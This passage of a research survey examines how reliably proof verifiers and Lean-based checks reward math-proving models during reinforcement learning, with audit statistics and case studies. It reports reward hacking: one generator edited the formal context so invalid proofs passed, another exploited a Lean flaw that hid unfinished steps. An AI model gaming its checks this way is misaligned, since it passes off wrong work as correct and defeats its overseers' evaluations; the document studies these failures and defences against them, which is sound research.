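Published checks are often much smaller. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, includes a manual audit of 50 decisions by its automatic proof judge. Auditors accepted 45 decisions, called 4 debatable and rejected 1. With one clear error in 50, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 9%. The FPR is even less certain if some of the 50 proofs were correct.

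The proofs also need to cover many problems. If a verifier tends to accept either all or none of the wrong proofs of a problem, 300 proofs of 20 problems provide little more information than 20 independent proofs. Even if the verifier accepted none of them, we could then conclude only that the FPR is below about 14%.

Expert time is the main requirement. The QEDBENCH experts took roughly 45 minutes per proof, and at that pace, reading 300 wrong proofs would take about 230 hours.

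On hard problems, experts can estimate a verifier's false positive rate (FPR) fairly well by reading only the proofs it accepts, because nearly every rejected proof is wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts 60 of 1,000 proofs, and experts find that 13 of those 60 are wrong. If all 940 rejected proofs are also wrong, the FPR is 13/953, or 1.4%. If 100 of the rejected proofs were correct, the FPR would be 13/853, or 1.5%.

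The proofs used to test the grader must come from the current generator. If a generator makes a certain error in one proof out of 10,000 before training, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of containing it. If training later raises the rate of this error to 10%, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance. Checking a small sample at regular intervals therefore protects better against exploitation than one large test at the start.

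### A reward for honest self-assessment

DeepSeekMath-V2 took a different approach, in which the generator also had to grade its own work. Shao and colleagues had noticed that their generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. They therefore made it write an analysis and a score after each proof, and rewarded both parts:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self)

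R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_self is the closeness of the generator's own score to the verifier's, measured by the same formula as in the verifier's training, multiplied by the meta-verification grade for the generator's analysis.

The next table shows the reward in five cases, assuming that the format is right and the analysis receives a meta-verification grade of 1.

| Proof | Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
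|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, and the generator admits it | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Wrong, and the generator denies it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, and neither finds the fault | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, and only the generator finds the fault | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

Admitting an error in its proof raises the generator's reward if the verifier also catches the error. If the verifier misses it, the admission lowers the reward by 0.24, because the generator's score for its own proof no longer matches the verifier's. The reward therefore trains the generator to judge its proofs as the verifier does, even when the verifier is wrong.

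The two models also shared much of their training. In every iteration, Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier and then started the generator from a copy of it. From the second iteration on, the verifier started from a model that combined the abilities of both, so a blind spot could pass from either model to the other.

### Faults that no analysis finds

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new labelled proofs. Shao and colleagues first used the verifier's analyses to help human annotators. They then automated the labelling, since generating more analyses raises the chance that at least one finds a real fault, and confirming a reported fault is easier than discovering it. In the last two iterations, automatic labels replaced human labels entirely.

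As described earlier, a proof counts as flawed if meta-verification confirms enough of the analyses that report a fault, and as correct if it confirms none. Suppose the verifier makes 64 independent analyses, and four confirmed ones are enough to count a proof as flawed. Suppose also that meta-verification confirms every real fault and no invented ones. A flawed proof then has the following chances.

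| Chance that one analysis finds the fault | Labelled flawed | Discarded or sent to experts | Labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 4% | 69% | 27% |
| 0.5% | under 0.1% | 27% | 73% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The procedure works well for faults that the verifier detects occasionally, but does nothing for faults that it never detects. The verifier would probably learn most from faults that it detects only rarely, but many proofs with such faults get no automatic label. If experts did not label these proofs in the last two iterations, the proofs never entered the training data.

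Suppose the generator writes 1,000 new proofs, of which 300 are correct and 35 contain a fault that no analysis finds. Even if the procedure makes no other errors, it labels 335 proofs as correct, and 35 of those (about 10%) are wrong. Yet 96.5% of all the labels are right, so a quality check on a random sample would show good agreement with experts.

Training discourages the next verifier from finding the fault in the 35 mislabelled proofs, because it loses reward when it does. The generator gets full reward for proofs with that fault, so it may write more of them, which would add more wrong labels to the next round.

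There is no direct evidence that this happened in DeepSeekMath-V2. Experts gave its contest proofs high marks, which makes it unlikely that such faults had become dominant, but Shao and colleagues did not publish the automatic labels' error rates for each iteration. Having experts check a random sample of the proofs labelled correct would test for this directly, because those proofs would contain any undetected faults.

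### What the training record cannot reveal

The difficulty is more general. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response. Suppose two training runs have the same generator, problems, random choices and verdicts, but every accepted response is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. Correctness affects training only through the verdicts, so both runs produce the same responses, rewards and updates, and no program that monitors only this record can tell them apart.

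For the same reason, no rule that uses only the record is guaranteed to make false positives rarer without also making correct responses rarer. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, for example, has no such guarantee because it depends only on the model's probabilities, not on which accepted responses are correct.

Some monitoring can still work despite this result. If a generator starts to submit single symbols as proofs, anyone who reads them can see that they are wrong, though they are relying on knowledge of mathematics that is not in the record.

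Moya and colleagues therefore audit some of the accepted responses to find out whether they are correct. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, g the share that are correct, and h the share that are wrong but accepted. Since the verifier accepts every correct response, p = g + h.

The method computes a change to the model that would make the audited false positives less likely. It removes the part of this change that would alter the growth rate of p and adds the rest to the normal training update. Because p still grows at the same rate at that moment, any reduction in h means an equal gain in g. The audits must cover the model's errors well enough, and the correction must be strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward.

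One experiment tested audits of the responses a verifier accepted. A small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and the rest wrong. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of all accepted responses, 97.2% were correct, and with audits of a random quarter, 95.2% were.

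The improvement is large, but the task has one obvious shortcut, and a program can provide perfect audit labels. Proof verifiers also reject some correct proofs, so the equation p = g + h does not hold for them, and fewer false positives do not guarantee more correct proofs.

The time that auditing takes is the larger obstacle. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of the 1,024 proofs in each training step. Auditing a quarter of them means reading about 26 proofs per step, or 12,800 in a run of 500 steps. At 45 minutes each, that would take experts about 9,600 hours. The experiments tested no audit rate below a quarter, so it isn't clear how well the correction works at a rate that experts would have time for. A stronger model could audit more proofs, but some of its labels would be wrong.

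### Who grades the trained generator?

The training verifier is the most convenient grader for evaluating the trained model, but the least informative. Shao and colleagues used their final verifier to compare DeepSeekMath-V2 with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 of their own problems, judging each proof by the majority of eight analyses. DeepSeekMath-V2 came first in all five areas of mathematics. But the comparison favours it, because it had been trained to satisfy a closely related verifier and the other two models had not. The experts' marks for its contest proofs are much better evidence.

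A different model is less likely to miss the same errors as the training verifier, but it may not be fully independent. Qu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro grade QED-Nano's final proofs. Gemini had also written the marking schemes for training and provided the reference marks for one of the tests used to choose GPT-OSS-20B. If Gemini overlooks a certain type of gap, its schemes may not penalise it, the test may favour graders that ignore it, and the final marks will not reveal it. The team's human check covered only 14 problems.

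Stronger models do not necessarily solve this. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang found that two leading models were poor at spotting errors in their own programs that had wrongly passed the tests. Even the best reader did far worse on these than on a weaker model's errors. Zhang also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of true labels an evaluation needs, however its bias is corrected. A newly trained generator may well be as good at mathematics as the models available to grade it.

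Human experts are therefore hard to replace, though they also disagree, as the two experts in the study by Ospanov and colleagues often did. It would be useful to have at least two experts grade a mixture of accepted proofs from before and after training, without telling them which are which. About 50 proofs from each stage would usually be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 60% in the share of accepted proofs that are correct. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% with reasonable reliability would take about 430 from each.

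## Would proofs checked by computer remove the problem?

Checking proofs by computer would remove most false positives, but not all. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. Some models have also passed Lean-based checks with invalid proofs by exploiting gaps in the software around Lean's core. Most mathematics is still written in prose, which Lean cannot check.

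### What Lean checks

To use Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and then its proof in Lean's formal language. A small trusted program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) points out that such proof assistants leave no room for ambiguity, unstated assumptions or skipped details. The earlier flawed proof that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for every odd n would fail at its last step, however confident its tone, because no rule leads from divisibility by 4 and by 6 to divisibility by 24.

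The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Suppose the translator writes "for some odd n" instead of "for every odd n". The case n = 1 then proves the statement, because 1³ − 1 = 0 is divisible by 24. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, but the proof does not solve the original problem, so counting it as a solution is a false positive.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover*, which describes a model from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that automatic translation into formal language sometimes changed a problem's meaning, and that some official benchmark statements did not match their problems either. Meituan used a language model to compare each formal statement with the original problem, so a fallible judge still decided whether the two matched.

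The team also used this judge to measure how well models translate. A problem counted as translated if at least one of eight attempts compiled and passed the judge, and the best system scored 100% on two benchmarks. If the judge accepted 10% of wrong translations at random, a model that translated nothing correctly could still get credit for 57% of the problems.

A mistranslated statement usually affects only one problem, so a generator cannot learn to exploit it across problems. The risk is greater if the generator also writes the statements, because it could learn to write ones that are easier to prove.

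### A pass rate that rose too fast

Ren and colleagues trained their generator with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise. Each iteration used 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 8,192 proofs. Besides Lean's kernel, such a reward needs other software to confirm that the generator proved the theorem it was given, without changing the meaning of the terms or leaving a step unfinished.

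A gap in this other software caused the previously mentioned surge in LongCat-Flash-Prover's pass rate around step 80. The checks confirmed only that the code compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged. The generator could still edit the formal context around the theorem, and it had learned to get invalid proofs accepted this way.

The team added a check that compares the structure of the whole submission with the original problem and resumed training from step 80. Both versions of the model then wrote proofs for 1,024 training problems.

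| Checks passed | Exploiting model, step 100 | Model trained with the repair, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Code compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Structure is also valid (the repair) | 27.9% | 48.7% |

If the repaired check is right, the old checks accepted 713 of the exploiting model's 738 invalid proofs, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 97%, and 203 of the other model's 525 invalid proofs, an FPR of 39%. As with language-model verifiers, the FPR depended heavily on which model wrote the proofs.

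The exploiting model also wrote far fewer valid proofs. Without figures from step 80, we can't tell whether it got worse at proving theorems or only stopped improving.

The repair did not completely stop the exploitation, since 203 of the other model's proofs would have passed the old checks but failed the new one. Training had resumed from a point where the surge was already under way, so some of the exploitation may have carried over. The new check may also reject some harmless proofs. The comparison was made only 16 steps after the repair, too early to show that the generator would not find another gap.

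### Proofs that rest on a missing step

The smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 7 billion parameters, produced 13 additional solutions on PutnamBench, a set of formalised university contest problems. Ren and colleagues attributed these to a skill that the model had discovered through reinforcement learning. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) cites their report as finding that the model had exploited a flaw in Lean's interface, which under certain conditions did not flag an unfinished step. If the two accounts concern the same proofs, the researchers at first mistook an exploit for mathematical ability.

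Lean lets users write a placeholder word where a proof is missing, and evaluators usually search the code for that word. Because of the flaw, a proof could depend on the placeholder without containing the word. Vamshi and Yang therefore had Lean list the assumptions each finished theorem depended on, and removed every proof that depended on the placeholder. They call this kernel-level auditing.

They tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 659 PutnamBench problems, using either independent attempts or a search that tries out several proof plans.

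| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

The audit removed between 31% and 44% of the solutions. Before the audit, raising the number of independent attempts from 32 to 128 appeared to solve five more problems, but only one of those gains remained afterwards. Each figure comes from a single run, and Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search for the invalid proofs.

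The audit found no such proofs from two other provers that had also learned from Lean's feedback, so a Lean reward does not always lead to this exploit. The audit shows what a proof assumes, but not whether the theorem was translated correctly.

Kernel-level auditing is still a sensible requirement for training as well as for benchmarks. It checks directly what a proof depends on instead of searching for suspicious text, and it takes little extra computation. Lean's public leaderboard similarly uses a separate program to verify submitted solutions.

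### Using Lean to label prose

Lean can also help train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary prose. Verifiers usually learn from expert scores or other models' verdicts, while *LeanPRM*, published in October 2026, takes its labels from Lean.

The researchers began with about 17,800 theorem statements already written in Lean. For each one, a Claude model wrote a proof in numbered steps, pairing each sentence with the Lean code for the same step. The model received no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes were genuine. Lean then checked the code. Steps before the first failure counted as correct, and the failing step and everything after it as incorrect.

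Some steps failed only because the Lean code was badly written. A second model call was meant to separate these failures from mathematical errors, and it also discarded proofs whose prose did not match the code. The final collection has 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of them incorrect, and 152,005 labelled steps, none of which were labelled by humans.

Claude Opus 5 audited a sample from the unfiltered collection without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed all proofs that had first failed because of a formalisation problem, but the judge still considered 13 of 30 supposedly faulty steps sound in each of the two largest remaining error types.

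Most of these label errors mark sound steps as wrong, so they are more likely to make a verifier too strict than too lenient. But the LeanPRM audit relied on a language model, which may have overlooked errors in the proofs labelled correct. DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labelling risks making a verifier too lenient, because it labels a proof correct when no analysis finds a fault.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to label each step and give an overall verdict. The reward was

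R = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × R_verdict

R_verdict is 1 if the verifier's verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a flawed proof, R_step is the share of correct steps labelled correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps labelled incorrect. For a correct proof, R_step is 1 only if the verifier labels every step correct. If the last two of six steps are incorrect and the verifier flags only the sixth, R_step is 1 × 0.5 and the total reward is 0.65.

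If a verifier typically received a reward of 0.65 for rejecting a flawed proof, it would score higher by accepting any proof with more than a 39% chance of being correct. As with meta-verification, this reward encourages the verifier to accept a proof when an error is hard to locate.

The next table compares this verifier with one trained the same way on PRM800K, a large set of human labels for the steps of short solutions. Each benchmark has its own accuracy measure, reported as a percentage.

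| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |

The Lean labels gave better results on four of the five benchmarks. LeanPRM-Bench is the weakest evidence because its proofs come from the same process as the training data. IMO-GradingBench scores are the average of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate, so a score of 66.4% means that the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by about 33 points. This gap is 14 points for the PRM800K verifier and 71 for Claude Fable 5.1.

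The researchers do not report FPRs, but the PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of the proofs on IMO-GradingBench, where only 30% were correct. This acceptance rate and the verifier's score imply an FPR of about 75%. The same calculation is not possible for the LeanPRM verifier. When it had to choose one of 16 proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

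The experiment does not establish that Lean caused the difference in results, because LeanPRM also differs from PRM800K in containing full proofs rather than short solutions. Training on the same proofs with labels from a language model would have tested whether the Lean labels mattered. The researchers leave using their verifier as a reward to future work. The verifier does not run Lean when it grades, so a generator could exploit its errors, as it could with any other language model.

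### Programs that check counterexamples

Some mathematical tasks can be checked without Lean. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to disprove false statements. They made each false statement by removing a condition from a true theorem. For example, n³ − n is divisible by 24 if n is an odd integer. Without the condition that n is odd, the statement is false, because 2³ − 2 = 6.

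Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a short Python program for each of 4,707 false statements. Each program tests whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion. With these programs as the reward, Qwen3-4B's success rate on 201 new statements rose from 30% to about 50%.

To audit the programs, one of the researchers examined 177 of their decisions by hand.

| | Program accepts | Program rejects | Total |
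|---|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexamples | 99 | 2 | 101 |
| Invalid counterexamples | 2 | 74 | 76 |
| Total | 101 | 76 | 177 |

Zouak and colleagues report a "false-accept rate" of 2.0%, which is one minus precision, since 2 of the 101 accepted outputs were invalid. The false positive rate is the share of invalid outputs that were accepted, which was 2 of 76, or 2.6%, in this sample.

The two numbers happen to be close here, but a program that accepted 90% of all outputs, with the same error rates among accepted and rejected ones, would have a false positive rate of about 15%. The 2.0% is based on only two errors, so the true rate could be as high as 7%.

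The audit found no reward hacking, but an accurate reward did not prevent a different problem. Two versions of the reward led to similar success at finding counterexamples. However, models rewarded only for complete success recognised true theorems as true 65% of the time, compared with 34% for models given partial credit. Every training statement was false, so the reward never directly measured this ability.

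This method suits counterexamples because a program can test a single object. A proof of a theorem usually has to cover infinitely many cases, so these programs cannot replace a proof verifier.

### Why language models still grade proofs

Translating a prose proof into Lean takes expert effort, because the translator must supply every detail that a human reader would fill in. Language models can do some of this work, but their ability varies widely. In the LongCat-Flash-Prover team's tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved only 1.2% of PutnamBench within 32 attempts per problem, while the team's own specialised model reached 41.5% with a longer search. A training reward that required Lean would give no credit for a correct argument that the generator could not formalise.

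Lean also needs definitions of the objects in a theorem. Its main library, mathlib, covers algebra well but has large gaps in areas such as differential geometry and partial differential equations. For many research problems, someone would have to build the missing theory first. Lean's leaderboard mostly avoids this because its problems were selected so that they can be stated with existing mathlib definitions.

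Translating proofs into Lean is becoming easier. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten research results, each with a Lean proof. According to the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, its model found the arguments and then wrote the Lean versions. Quartz (2026) took the absence of placeholders in the code as a sign that every step was verified. Vamshi and Yang's audit shows why checking for placeholders alone is not enough, but anyone can run the stricter check on published files.

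OpenAI's larger release on October 6, 2026 shows that much proof checking still depends on reading. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Many proofs came with Lean versions, but OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others could contain errors, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports.

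OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs at that point, so the rest still depended on human or language-model review.

A Lean proof also does little to explain a result. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the independent group of mathematicians advising OpenAI said people would need time to understand the work and connect it with existing mathematics. For that, they need a readable argument. Even when the Lean proof is valid, the accompanying prose may skip a necessary condition or describe a different argument, so a person or a language model still has to check it.
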